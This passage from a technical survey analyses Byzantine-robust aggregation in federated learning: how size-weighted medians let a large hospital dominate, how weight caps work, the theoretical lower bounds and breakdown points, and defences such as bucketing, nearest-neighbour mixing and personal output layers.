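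The geometric median gives the same result. If x_0 is centre 0's update and p_0 its size weight, the triangle inequality gives, for any point v,

Σ p_i‖v − x_i‖ ≥ Σ p_i‖x_0 − x_i‖ + (2p_0 − 1)‖v − x_0‖.

When p_0 is above one half, the last term is positive unless v = x_0, so x_0 is the only minimiser.

In the toy example with clients at 0, 0 and 6, if the client at 6 held 53.4% of the data, the weighted median would return 6 and exclude the other two.

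The measured weights match this arithmetic. Malkani defines a client's relative influence as its actual share of the aggregate divided by its nominal share. In runs without attackers, centre 0 had a relative influence of 1.87, or 1/0.534, and the others had between 0.00 and 0.01. Accuracy was 43.1% on centre 1's patients, compared with 74.3% under size-weighted averaging, and 33.5% on centre 4's patients, compared with 48.8%.

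The pooled score hides much of this. The weighted median scored 48.9% on all ISIC2019 test images, compared with 54.8% for weighted averaging and 44.3% for the unweighted median. Someone who looked only at the pooled score would conclude that size weights had improved the median.

Under the two weighted medians, centres 1 to 5 also gained almost nothing from taking part. When one of them left the federation, its accuracy on its own patients fell by at most 0.7 points. Under other rules on ISIC2019, a centre's accuracy fell by as much as 42 points when it left.

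A client can lose all influence on the weighted median even when no client holds a majority of the records. In the heart data, any two of Cleveland, Hungary and VA hold more than half of the records, so Switzerland's 6.2% cannot give any one of them a majority. The weighted median is therefore always the middle value of the three larger hospitals, and Switzerland's measured influence was exactly zero. The score of the worst-served hospital fell from 63.0% under weighted averaging to 58.8% under the weighted median.

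### Which hospitals the unweighted rules discount

Without size weights, the medians, the trimmed mean and centered clipping generally gave the least influence to hospitals whose updates were furthest from the aggregate. The smallest hospital had the least influence on the heart data, but larger clients tended to have the least on the other two datasets. The table shows the client with the lowest relative influence when all hospitals were honest.

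| Rule | Heart | TCGA-BRCA | ISIC2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.64 | centre 0, 0.48 |
| Geometric median | Switzerland, 0.66 | West, 0.40 | centre 0, 0.43 |
| Centered clipping | Switzerland, 0.64 | West, 0.87 | centre 0, 0.83 |

West and South are the second- and third-largest regions in TCGA-BRCA. Across clients, the rank correlation between update distance and influence was between −0.49 and −1.00. Each coefficient is imprecise because there were only four or six clients per dataset, but all were negative. Size correlated positively with influence on the heart data and negatively on the other two datasets.

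Reducing a hospital's influence did not always lower the score. On the heart data, the unweighted median scored 72.8%, compared with 70.9% for unweighted averaging, and the worst-served hospital also did better. On ISIC2019, the median halved the influence of the centre with the most images and scored 5.3 points lower than averaging. However, accuracy on the smallest centre's patients rose from 76.6% to 91.3% under the geometric median.

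Krum lowered scores the most. On TCGA-BRCA, it selected Canada, the smallest region, at 4.4 times its nominal share and scored 69.0, compared with 82.0 for averaging. On ISIC2019, it never selected centre 0 and scored 23.2%, less than half of what averaging scored.

### Data loss and attack damage

The next table breaks down the effect, in percentage points, of an attack by a large hospital. The attack damage is an average over several attacks.

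| Attacker | Median: data loss | Median: attack damage | Weighted median: data loss | Weighted median: attack damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (40.9%) | −19.1 | +0.3 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Hungary (35.4%) | −17.6 | −1.6 | 0.0 | −9.8 |
| Northeast (28.6%) | −4.4 | −3.6 | −4.7 | −7.9 |
| Centre 0 (53.4%) | −7.5 | −3.8 | −11.4 | −25.1 |

Nearly all of the unweighted median's 19-point drop under attack from Cleveland also occurs in the control where Cleveland does not participate, so the attack itself explains little of it. On ISIC2019, by contrast, the weighted median outputs whatever centre 0 sends, and its accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

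When two centres other than centre 0 were attackers, the weighted median on ISIC2019 showed no data loss and no attack damage. Centre 0 held a majority of the weight, so the attackers had no influence on the median.

The loss that Malkani labels "data loss" depends on the aggregation rule as well as on the missing records. Cleveland's absence caused a loss of 1.9 points under weighted averaging, 8.2 under unweighted averaging and 19.1 under the unweighted median. Without Cleveland, the median is taken over three hospitals, and the two smaller ones can outvote Hungary although they hold 40% of the remaining records. The weighted median follows Hungary, which now holds 59.9%. This probably explains much of the unweighted median's larger loss, so Malkani's label understates the effect of that rule.

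Weighting by dataset size inside the robust rule can also help. On the heart data, averaged over all attackers, the weighted medians and weighted centered clipping lost 4.6 to 4.9 points, compared with 6.0 to 8.4 for the unweighted robust rules. With four hospitals, the unweighted robust rules gave almost no protection on average, ending at 64.1% to 65.0%, about the same as the 64.3% of unweighted averaging.

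The table leaves out the "A Little Is Enough" attack because in these runs the attacker built its malicious update from a mean that included its own honest update. This returned some of the missing information and distorted the comparison with the control. With so few clients, the standard formula also gives z = 0 for one attacker, which makes the attacker send the plain mean. Malkani added a version with z = 1. On the heart data, this version was the mildest attack on average, but it lowered the worst-served honest hospital's score by 9.5 points under the unweighted median, while barely changing it under unweighted averaging.

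### Filtering by count and weighting afterwards

Malkani's remedy is to treat all clients equally when choosing which values to discard, then weight the remaining values by dataset size. For the trimmed mean with six clients and f = 1, the server drops the highest and lowest values in each coordinate, regardless of which clients sent them, and takes the size-weighted average of the other four.

If centre 0 is malicious and the server keeps its value, at least one honest value lies on each side of it. Centre 0 therefore cannot move the result outside the range of honest values, but it can still move it a long way within that range. In a coordinate where the server drops centres 1 and 2, centre 0 has 78% of the remaining weight. The remedy limits the values an attacker can use but not its weight, and it protects less when honest hospitals differ more.

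When centre 0 attacked, this version of the trimmed mean lost 3.0 points, and Multi-Krum with weights applied after selection lost 1.7. The three rules with weights inside the filter lost between 16.1 and 25.1 points. Weighting after selection also kept part of the benefit of size weights. Without attackers, Multi-Krum scored 52.7% on ISIC2019 with weights and 48.0% without, while weighted averaging scored 54.8%.

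The filter can still exclude honest clients. Multi-Krum discarded centre 3 in the attack-free runs, and the worst-served centre scored 39.8%, nine points less than under weighted averaging. On TCGA-BRCA, later weighting also increased the damage from an attack by Northeast, from 4.7 to 6.9 points for the trimmed mean. Using weights inside the rule increased the damage more, for example from 6.9 to 14.5 points for the geometric median, even though Northeast holds far less than half of the data.

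The other option Malkani recommended was centered clipping without size weights. It scored within 0.2 points of unweighted averaging on TCGA-BRCA and ISIC2019, and 2.5 points above it on the heart data. An attack by the largest hospital lowered the score by at most 2.9 points on the heart data and ISIC2019, but by 8.7 on TCGA-BRCA. Using this rule means losing the gain from size weights, which was 5.2 points for plain averaging on ISIC2019.

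The arithmetic of majority control holds for any model, but the measured losses may not apply to other models or federations. All the models were linear, and the ISIC2019 classifier used image features from a fixed, pretrained network. The audit covers only federations of four and six clients. The TCGA-BRCA test data contains 32 deaths, four of them in South, so its regional results are weak evidence. The published intervals measure variation between random seeds, but not how much the scores would change with other patients, and Switzerland's test set has only 16 patients. A single author carried out the audit, but checked the code against FLamby's published averaging results and released it with the run records.

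### False reports of dataset size

Malkani assumed that hospitals report their true dataset sizes, which a server usually cannot check. Centre 5 has 351 images, and the other five centres together have 18,246. If centre 5 reported 18,247, it would hold a majority of the weight and could set the weighted median.

An attacker with little data can also gain weight by claiming a dataset of ordinary size. In *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) gave honest clients 2,500 CIFAR-10 images each and attackers 100. The attackers claimed to have as much data as everyone else, so they received the same weight. With eight attackers among 20 clients, accuracy fell by about 20% under Multi-Krum and under FABA, a rule that discards the updates furthest from the mean. Label flipping and sign flipping reduced accuracy by only 2% to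 5% in the same setting. Those two attacks also left the federation without honest data from the attackers, so missing data probably explains only a small part of the larger drop. The honest clients' data was IID, so differences like those between hospitals played no part in this result.

One possible defence is to estimate dataset sizes instead of asking clients for them. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) uses each client's uploaded gradients to predict how much data it has. When some clients misreported their sizes, this improved the global model's performance by an average of 3.17% over four common aggregation methods. But a fully malicious client also chooses its gradients, and might design them to make its dataset seem larger. *Mosaic* (2025), a federated method that weights clients by reported counts, suggests comparing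 those counts with the quality of each client's uploads.

### Capping the weights

A server can also limit how much any reported size counts. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, replace each reported size m_i with min(m_i, U). Let α be the largest share of clients that may be malicious, and α* the largest share of weight that the aggregation rule can tolerate from them. The server picks the largest cap U that satisfies

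(sum of the αn largest capped sizes) / (sum of all capped sizes) ≤ α*.

The condition covers the worst case, in which the malicious clients report the largest dataset sizes. For a weighted median, α* must be below ½.

Portnoy and colleagues tested the cap on next-character prediction in Shakespeare, with one client per speaker, and on MNIST, split at random among 100 clients of very different sizes. In one test, a single attacker claimed 10 million examples, which on MNIST is over 99% of the total weight. In another, 10% of clients claimed a million each. When the server weighted clients by the claimed sizes without a cap, even the median and the trimmed mean did worse than a random classifier. With α = 10% and α* = 50%, the capped versions were nearly as accurate as without attacks. When all clients were honest, capping lowered accuracy only slightly, whereas ignoring sizes altogether lowered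 it more, especially for the median.

Caps are much weaker with only six clients. Suppose one ISIC2019 centre may be malicious and the server uses a weighted median. The five smaller centres report 8,667 images in total, so the largest allowed cap is 8,666. Centre 0 then has just under half of the weight, and the median still returns centre 0's value in every coordinate where that value is neither the highest nor the lowest. If centre 5 claims 10 million images instead, the cap rises to 18,245 and centre 5 receives just under half of the weight, although it holds only 1.9% of the images.

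When all reports are true, guarding against two malicious centres lowers the cap to 2,751. This cuts centre 0's weight from 53.4% to 25.0% and raises centre 5's from 1.9% to 3.2%. A server meant to minimise the average loss per image now minimises a differently weighted average, so the protection itself introduces aggregation bias.

If m is the sum of the reported sizes m_i and m̃ is the sum after capping each size at U, then capping changes a capped client's weight from m_i/m to U/m̃ and multiplies every other client's weight by m/m̃. Portnoy and colleagues also give an upper bound on the resulting change in the objective, but the bound does not hold in general. With three clients of sizes 1, 2 and 9, a cap of 2 and losses of 25, 25 and 21, the weighted loss rises from 22 to 23.4, although the formula allows no change.

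### Guarantees based on the share of weight

If clients have unequal weights, a limit on the number of malicious clients does not limit their influence. Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, therefore state their condition in terms of weight. Client i has weight s_i, and the honest clients' weights must satisfy

Σ s_i (honest clients) ≥ (1 − λ) Σ s_i (all clients), with λ < ½.

Let x̄ be the weighted mean of the honest updates and ρ² a bound on their weighted average squared distance from it. The honest updates must be independent of each other. A rule meets the definition if the expected squared distance between its output and x̄ is at most c_λρ². For the weighted coordinate-wise median and the weighted geometric median,

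c_λ = (1 + λ/(1 − 2λ))².

This is 9 when malicious clients hold 40% of the weight, and it grows without limit as their share approaches one half.

With no malicious clients, c_λ is 1, which allows one hospital to control the result. If all six ISIC2019 centres are honest, the squared distance from centre 0's update to the weighted mean is at most (1 − 0.534)/0.534 = 0.87 times the weighted variance. The weighted median can therefore satisfy the guarantee even if five of the six centres have no influence on it.

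Dahan and Levy reduce the error with an extra step. The server sorts the updates by distance from the weighted median and keeps the nearest ones until they hold a share 1 − λ of the weight, counting only part of the last client's weight if necessary. It then takes their weighted average. The constant becomes 60λ(1 + c_λ), which goes to zero with λ. This proved constant is smaller than the median's only when λ is below about 0.8%, although the method may do better in practice.

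The theory covers asynchronous training, in which the server updates the model whenever any client responds. A client's weight is the number of updates it has sent, which the server can count directly. The theory assumes that, at every point in training, malicious clients have sent at most a share λ of the updates. For smooth convex losses, bounded gradient noise and bounded variation in each client's delays, the gap to the best possible loss shrinks to zero at a rate of order 1/√T. There is no error floor because the theory also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from one distribution, an assumption that hospitals with different patients do not meet.

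RAGA, the method in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity* (Zuo, Yan and colleagues, 2024), allows non-IID data. It takes the size-weighted geometric median of the clients' average local gradients. It requires C > ½, where C is the honest clients' share of all the data used for weighting. With one malicious centre on ISIC2019, this condition fails only if that centre is centre 0.

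Let Γ bound the squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the gradient of the overall loss, σ² the variance of gradient noise, and ε the numerical error in computing the median. For smooth losses that need not be convex, with suitably decreasing step sizes, the bound on the average squared gradient norm approaches

(16C²Γ + 8C²σ² + 2ε²) / (2C − 1)²

at a rate of 1/T^(2/3 − δ), for any δ between 0 and 2/3. In this error floor, the coefficient of Γ is 16 when every client is honest, about 20 when honest clients hold 90% of the data, and 144 when they hold 60%. The overall loss in this theorem also includes the malicious clients' data, so it differs from the honest objective.

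The theorem assumes that gradients are bounded everywhere. Zuo and colleagues keep this assumption in a second theorem, which states that convergence is faster for strongly convex losses. The gradients of such losses grow without limit as the parameters move away from the minimum, so strong convexity conflicts with bounded gradients unless training stays within a bounded region.

In the experiments with RAGA, 50 clients held non-IID shares of CIFAR-10. RAGA's accuracy with a convolutional network fell only from 79.25% to 77.14% as the malicious share of the data rose from zero to 40%, while the accuracy of plain averaging dropped to 10% at the smallest malicious share tested. The attackers sent only random Gaussian noise, which is much easier to resist than updates designed to resemble those of an unusual honest client.

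## Two federations the server cannot tell apart

A malicious client can invent a dataset and follow the training procedure exactly. Its updates are then the same as those of an honest client with unusual data, so no test of the updates can expose it. Every aggregation method that relies only on what clients send therefore has a minimum worst-case error.

Suppose eight of ten clients report the value 0 and the other two report 4. The server wants the mean of the honest values. It knows that two clients are malicious (f = 2), but not which two.

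- If the two clients at 4 are malicious, the honest mean is 0.
- If they are honest and two of the clients at 0 are malicious, the honest clients hold six 0s and two 4s, and their mean is 8/8 = 1.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it gives the same answer v. Its error is |v| in the first case and |v − 1| in the second. These add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5. Randomising the answer does not help, because the expected errors also add up to at least 1.

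More training does not help either. Suppose client i's loss is ½(θ − a_i)², where a_i is its value. A client with value 4 sends the gradient θ − 4 in every round, whether its data is real or invented. The two cases would look identical to the server even with larger batches and complete records of what each client sent.

The answer 0.5 has the smallest worst-case error. It gives the pair at 4 a combined weight of 12.5%, halfway between the correct weights of 25% if they are honest and 0% if they are malicious. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 0, as does any rule that always discards the outlying pair. This is correct if the pair is malicious, but if the pair is honest, it excludes two honest clients and misses the honest mean by 1.

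A rule has robustness coefficient κ if its squared error is at most κ times the honest variance, whichever eight clients are honest. Any such rule must exclude the pair at 4, because the eight clients at 0 have no variance and the rule must return exactly 0 if they are the honest ones. If the pair is honest instead, the squared error is 1 and the honest variance is 3, so κ is at least 1/3. The general lower bound on κ is f/(n − 2f). *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) lists this bound beside the larger coefficients of common rules.

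### How the error grows with honest disagreement

The same argument works for any n and f. Let f clients report z and the rest report 0. If the clients at z are honest, the honest mean is fz/(n − f), and the honest variance is

G² = f(n − 2f)z² / (n − f)².

If they are malicious, the honest mean is 0. In one of the two cases, the server's error is at least half the distance between these means, so

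error² ≥ ¼ · f²z²/(n − f)² = ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G².

With ten clients and z = 4, G² is 3 and the right side is ¼, the square of 0.5. For these losses, the gradient of the honest objective at v is v minus the honest mean, so the formula also bounds the squared gradient.

Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of this kind. They took the case B = 0 of gradient dissimilarity. For any algorithm, they showed, there are smooth, strongly convex losses on which the honest loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times

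(f/n) · G² / μ,

however long training runs. Here μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. Dividing by μ makes sense because in a flatter bowl the same error in the gradient moves the minimum further. The squared gradient stays above a constant times (f/n)G². Karimireddy and colleagues called this a very strong negative result, since it seemed to rule out robust training in real federations.

The relevant G² is the disagreement among honest clients that the server must allow for, which may be more than actually exists. When the pair at 4 is malicious, the eight honest clients agree perfectly, yet the server cannot guarantee an answer of 0 without risking a larger error in the other case. If it knew in advance that G = 0, it could tell which case it faced. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that malicious clients could not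 then deviate without standing out as outliers. The same paper shows that when the server must also hide each client's contribution for privacy, this requirement adds error proportional to G² even without malicious clients.

### Honest losses with different curvatures

When B = 0, a server can seemingly tolerate any minority of malicious clients, because the factor f/(n − 2f) becomes infinite only when half the clients are malicious. This assumption fails even in least-squares regression, as the earlier example with gradients θ and 0 showed. It fails whenever two clients' inputs differ in size, because a client with one example, input x and target y, has the gradient x²θ − xy and therefore curvature x².

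A construction in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) separates the two kinds of disagreement. Two honest clients have losses that differ in curvature by an amount set by d and in slope by an amount set by s:

F_1(θ) = ½(μ + d)θ² + sθ and F_2(θ) = ½(μ − d)θ² − sθ.

Their average is ½μθ², which has its minimum at θ = 0. The squared distance between each client's gradient and the mean gradient is (dθ + s)². At the optimum this equals s², so G² must be at least s². Far from the optimum the d²θ² term dominates. It equals (d/μ)² times the squared mean gradient, so B² must be at least (d/μ)². B therefore reflects how much the clients' curvatures differ.

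Allouah and colleagues worked out what B does to the lower bound. They assumed that the honest objective F_H is smooth and strongly convex with smallest curvature μ, and that the honest losses satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity with G > 0. No algorithm can then guarantee any finite error once

f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

This fraction is the breakdown point. Below it, every algorithm has some problem on which its output θ_out satisfies

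F_H(θ_out) − F_min ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

With B = 0, this is exactly the bound from the argument with 0 and z. For the ten clients, it gives an excess loss of ½ × 0.5² = 1/8.

The proof again compares two cases, but now uses three groups of quadratic losses.

| Clients | Number | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First group | f | (α/2)‖θ − z‖² |
| Middle group | n − 2f | (1/(2K))‖θ‖² |
| Last group | f | (α/2)‖θ‖² |

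In one case the last group is malicious, and in the other the first group is. The middle group is always honest. The honest optimum is at 0 in the second case, and in the first case it is at

θ* = z · fα / (fα + (n − 2f)/K).

The server sees the same losses in both federations, so it misses one of the two optima by at least half the distance between them. When α = 1/K, all the curvatures are equal and this is the earlier example. When α is larger, the first group has a steeper loss than the middle group and pulls the honest optimum further towards z. B limits how much steeper that loss can be, and G limits the size of z.

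The next table gives the bound for n = 10 and f = 2. The last three columns use the proof's choice of losses with μ = 1 and G² = 3.

| B² | Breakdown point | Smallest guaranteed excess loss | Outer curvature α | Middle curvature 1/K | Distance between optima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | G²/(24μ) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1/3 | G²/(16μ) | 2 | 2/3 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1/4 | G²/(8μ) | 3 | 1/3 | 1.73 |
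| 3 | 1/5 | none possible | 4 | close to 0 | no limit |

In the last row, the six middle clients have almost flat losses and hardly influence the honest optimum. Two clients pull towards z and two pull towards 0, and one of these pairs is malicious. The malicious clients are therefore half of the four that matter, although they make up only a fifth of the federation.

This also explains the formula 1/(2 + B²). Suppose only f of the n − f honest clients have a non-zero gradient. The variance of the honest gradients is then (n − 2f)/f times their squared mean. If B² is at least (n − 2f)/f, the gradient dissimilarity condition allows f honest clients to determine the optimum alone, and f malicious clients can pose as another such group. Solving B² = (n − 2f)/f for f/n gives 1/(2 + B²). The other honest clients, whose losses are nearly flat, also disagree very little at the optimum, so z can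 grow without exceeding the limit set by G.

Small federations reach this limit easily. If one of four hospitals is malicious, the malicious fraction is 1/4, and no guarantee is possible when B² is 2 or more. With one malicious hospital in six, the threshold rises to 4.

### How large B can be

For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues give a pair of constants that always works. If no honest client's loss has curvature above L_max, it is enough to take

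G² = twice the average squared honest gradient at the optimum, and B² = 2L_max/μ − 1.

The ratio of L_max to μ is often large in real problems. At a ratio of 100, B² is 199 and the breakdown point is 1/201, so the guarantee would fail with one malicious client among 200. Gaucher and colleagues use a slightly smaller worst-case value for B², 2(L/μ − 1), and the conclusion is much the same.

These values are sufficient, but a federation may satisfy the condition with a far smaller B. For the three clients with minima at 0, 0 and 6, where the third has four times the curvature of the others, the formula gives G² = 64 and B² = 3. The condition also holds with G² = 64 and B² = 1, or with G² = 192 and B² = 0.6. Lowering B² from 3 to 1 raises the breakdown point from 1/5 to 1/3. Lowering it further to 0.6 raises the breakdown point to about 38% but triples G². One set of clients therefore has many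 valid pairs (G, B). The theorem describes the hardest problem for each pair, which may be much harder than the problem these clients pose.

### Experiments near the breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues tested for breakdown with logistic regression on MNIST. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine malicious clients flipped the signs of their updates. The server first averaged each update with its nearest neighbours and then applied the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four rules failed to converge once malicious clients made up more than a quarter of the federation. This threshold is approximate because three malicious clients make up 23% and four make up 29%.

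The result shows that robust rules can fail well before half the clients are malicious. It is weaker evidence for the formula 1/(2 + B²), because the experiment did not measure B independently. A breakdown at 1/4 would correspond to B² = 2. To estimate G and B on this task, the researchers evaluated gradients at 101 points on a line between the optimum and a distant starting point, then chose the pair that minimized the error bound. They searched only up to the value of B² at which the bound becomes infinite, so the estimate cannot show where breakdown should occur. It does show that a single constant G² gives a far larger error bound than a pair (G, B).

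The failure of four rules under one attack also does not prove that every rule would fail. In a separate test, seven honest clients held one data point each for a least-squares regression, and three more clients, 30% of the total, were malicious. Training succeeded under sign flipping, inner-product manipulation, "A Little Is Enough" and mimic, so a quarter is not a universal threshold for the share of malicious clients.

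A larger version of this regression had 20 honest clients and up to 19 malicious ones. The theoretical upper bound followed the shape of the measured error on a logarithmic scale. But when more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, the bound exceeded the initial training loss and was therefore uninformative. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to loose constants in the proof.

### Problems that avoid the worst case

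The lower bound applies to a server that trains one shared model and has no data of its own. A small trusted dataset can let the server tell the two cases apart. Without one, the server can at best match the bound. Averaging updates before filtering them does so up to a constant factor.

Some problems are easier than the worst case because one model can fit every honest client. In that case every honest gradient is zero at the optimum and G = 0. Karimireddy and colleagues argued that large neural networks typically satisfy this condition because they have enough parameters to fit all the training data. As training proceeds, the honest gradients become more alike and attacks stand out more clearly. They proved that the gradient then goes to zero despite malicious clients, provided that

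B² < 1 / (60c · f/n),

where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With 20% malicious clients and c = 1, B² must be below 1/12. The later analysis by Allouah and colleagues, for clients that send exact gradients, requires only κB² < 1. Neither result helps if clients contradict each other. If two clinics give different diagnoses for identical images, no single model can fit both, however large it is.

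In other problems B is small. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) calculates the gradient spread for linear regression instead of assuming a bound on it. It requires every client's inputs to be uncorrelated and scaled to the same size. Client i's exact gradient is then 2(θ − θ_i), where θ_i is the parameter that generated its data. All clients have the same curvature, so B = 0.

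In practice each client estimates this gradient from τ examples, and chance differences between the samples make the clients' curvatures differ, with B² of order 1/τ. With enough examples, κB² < 1 holds for any minority of malicious clients, so the server can tolerate them. The remaining error is κ times the average squared distance between the honest clients' θ_i, plus terms that shrink with more data or more rounds.

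This agrees with the lower bound, since the ten clients at 0 and 4 also have equal curvatures and still cannot avoid an error of 0.5. Hospitals with different patient populations would not meet the requirement on the inputs unless they could first transform their data, and for that they would need to know how the inputs vary and correlate. The proof also needs fresh examples in every round, whereas most clients reuse a fixed dataset.

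### Shared representations with personal output layers

A federation can also avoid the conflict by letting clients use different models. At one extreme, each client trains alone and malicious clients cannot affect it, but it learns nothing from the others. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini et al., 2024) studies models between this extreme and full collaboration, and identifies conditions under which full collaboration does strictly worse than a tuned mixture of the two. The best degree of collaboration depends on how much the clients' data differs and how many malicious clients the system must tolerate.

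A second approach shares only part of the model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) split each model into a shared representation that turns an input into a list of features and a personal linear output layer that turns those features into a prediction. Each round has three steps.

1. Each client fits its own output layer to one batch of data, using the current representation.
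2. It computes the gradient for the representation on a second, independent batch and sends the server a running average of these gradients.
3. The server combines the averages with a robust rule and updates the representation.

The output layers account for the differences between clients. Suppose the true representation, with a suitable output layer for each honest client, fits that client's data apart from noise. Once the representation is correct and the output layers are fitted, every honest client's representation gradient is close to zero, even if the output layers differ greatly. The honest clients then agree on the representation, which is the part of the model that the server aggregates.

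Toso and colleagues proved an error bound in which every term shrinks with more training rounds or more data per client, and no term depends on the distance between the honest clients' models. The lower bound for a single model still holds, because this method minimises a different objective, the average honest loss when each client has its own output layer. In the example with ten clients, those at 4 could keep the answer 4 and those at 0 could keep 0, so the server would no longer need to identify the malicious pair.

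The proof requires that one representation suit all honest clients and that training start close to it and stay nearby. Clients must solve for their output layers exactly and draw fresh data in every round. The coefficient κ must also be below a threshold, so the proof does not cover every minority of malicious clients. Toso and colleagues leave open whether this restriction is necessary. One of the data terms grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation divided by the number of examples per client. For a network with a million parameters, each client might need millions of fresh examples per round to make that term small.

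The experiments used much less data than that. In each round of the image tests, 50 honest and five malicious clients took part. The server again averaged neighbouring updates before applying Krum or the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, with Krum under the mimic attack, average accuracy on the clients' own test data was 46.4% with one shared model and 88.5% with personal output layers. On FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset divided by writer, it rose from 70.3% to 92.4%.

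The CIFAR-10 gain probably overstates the improvement in robustness, because personal output layers would raise accuracy considerably even without an attack. Each client held only two of the ten classes, so its personal output layer had to distinguish only those two, while the shared model had to distinguish all ten. Guessing between a client's two classes would score about 50%, more than the shared model achieved.

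Toso and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing each method with its own attack-free accuracy. On FEMNIST, they kept five malicious clients in each round and varied the number of honest ones. With ten honest clients, a third of the participants were malicious, and the method with personal output layers still scored close to 90% under the mimic attack. The single shared model stayed well below its attack-free accuracy and deteriorated sharply when there were few honest clients.

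The gains were smaller when every client had the same task. In one experiment, each client was a school, the task was to predict exam scores, and five of the 25 clients in each round were malicious. Personal output layers reduced the squared error by 3.5% to 17.7%, depending on the attack and the aggregation rule.

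## Averaging updates before filtering them

For a federation that needs one shared model, the lower bound means that no server can guarantee an error below order (f/n)G². Krum and the two medians do not achieve this bound, because their worst-case error stays a fixed multiple of the honest variance however small f/n is. This is also why they could ignore honest clients with rare digits when nobody was attacking. Two methods fix this by averaging updates in groups before applying the rule. Bucketing forms the groups at random, and nearest-neighbour mixing forms them by distance.

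### Random groups

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, takes three steps in every round.

1. The server shuffles the updates.
2. It cuts the shuffled list into groups of s, called buckets, and averages each one.
3. It applies Krum, a median or another robust rule to the bucket averages.

With n = 20 updates, f = 2 of them malicious, and s = 2 updates per bucket, there are ten buckets. The average of two honest updates has the same expected value as one honest update and about half the variance. But one malicious update can set its bucket's average to any value. In 18 of 19 shuffles, the two malicious updates land in different buckets, so the attackers' share rises from 10% of the updates to 20% of the bucket averages.

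Suppose the 18 honest clients are split evenly between +1 and −1, and both malicious clients send the same update as an honest client at +1. The server receives eleven +1s and nine −1s, so the median is +1 and the clients at −1 have no influence. After bucketing in pairs, each average is −1, 0 or +1. The median of the ten averages is 0, the honest mean, in 98.5% of shuffles and 0.5 in the rest.

Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule a robust aggregator if its output x̂ satisfies

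E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ cδρ²

for every malicious fraction δ up to some δ_max below ½. Here x̄ is the honest mean, ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between any two honest updates, and c is a constant. With δ = 0 the rule must return the honest average exactly, which the plain median does not do. The rule may use δ but not ρ², because the spread of honest updates changes during training. Centered clipping meets the error bound without bucketing for δ up to 0.1, but its radius depends on ρ².

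Karimireddy and colleagues proved that bucketing makes Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median robust if each bucket holds s updates, where s is δ_max/δ rounded down and δ is the fraction of clients that are malicious. δ_max must be below ¼ for Krum and below ½ for the medians. With two malicious clients among 20, that gives s = 2 for Krum and s = 4 for the medians. Bucketing reduces the spread from ρ² to ρ²/s, or roughly δρ²/δ_max, so a rule whose error is a fixed multiple of the spread now has an error of order δρ². The bound for the coordinate-wise median is also multiplied by the number of model parameters, a factor they suspected came from how they measured the spread.

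In a test with centered clipping, larger buckets made training converge faster, but Karimireddy and colleagues judged that s = 2 can be good enough. The next table shows test accuracy in per cent on non-IID data from their digit experiments with s = 2. Each cell gives the accuracy without bucketing, then with it.

| Rule | No attackers, unequal classes | Mimic attack, equal classes |
|---|---|---|
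| Krum | 89.90 → 93.27 | 37.33 → 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 → 95.59 | 64.27 → 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 → 97.34 | 78.93 → 91.17 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 → 98.75 | 91.53 → 92.56 |

In the first column, a model that classified the four most common digits perfectly and got the rest wrong would score about 94%, and one that did the same with five would score about 97%. Bucketing therefore seems to have restored accuracy on about two digits for the medians, though the clients with the rarest digits probably still had little influence. Under the mimic attack, plain averaging scored 92.67%, still slightly higher than every robust rule.

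### Groups of nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing* by Allouah and colleagues, involves no chance. The server replaces each update x_i by the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting x_i itself:

y_i = (1/(n − f)) Σ x_j, summing over those neighbours.

It then applies a robust rule to y_1, …, y_n. In the example with eleven +1s and nine −1s, each client has 18 neighbours. A client at +1 averages eleven +1s and seven −1s, which gives 0.22, and a client at −1 averages nine of each, which gives 0. The median of the mixed updates is 0.22, compared with 1 for the unmixed updates.

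Mixing does not help every minority. With eight clients at 0, two at 4 and f = 2, the clients at 0 average only zeros, and the two at 4 move to 1. The median is still 0, and any rule with a finite robustness coefficient κ must also output 0 in this case.

The method works because an honest client's neighbours are mostly the honest clients. Its n − f neighbours and the n − f honest clients differ by at most f members, and any malicious update among the neighbours is at least as close as the honest update it displaced. Allouah and colleagues used this to prove that the variance of the mixed honest updates, plus the squared shift of their mean, is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance. A rule with coefficient κ then has, after mixing, a coefficient of at most

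κ′ = (8f/(n − f)) (κ + 1).

This has the right order in f/n, but the constants are large. The table applies the formula to the coordinate-wise median with 100 clients.

| Malicious clients | κ, median alone | κ′, median after mixing | Lowest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.08 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 4.46 | 2.30 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5.06 | 5.39 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 7.11 | 16.22 | 0.33 |

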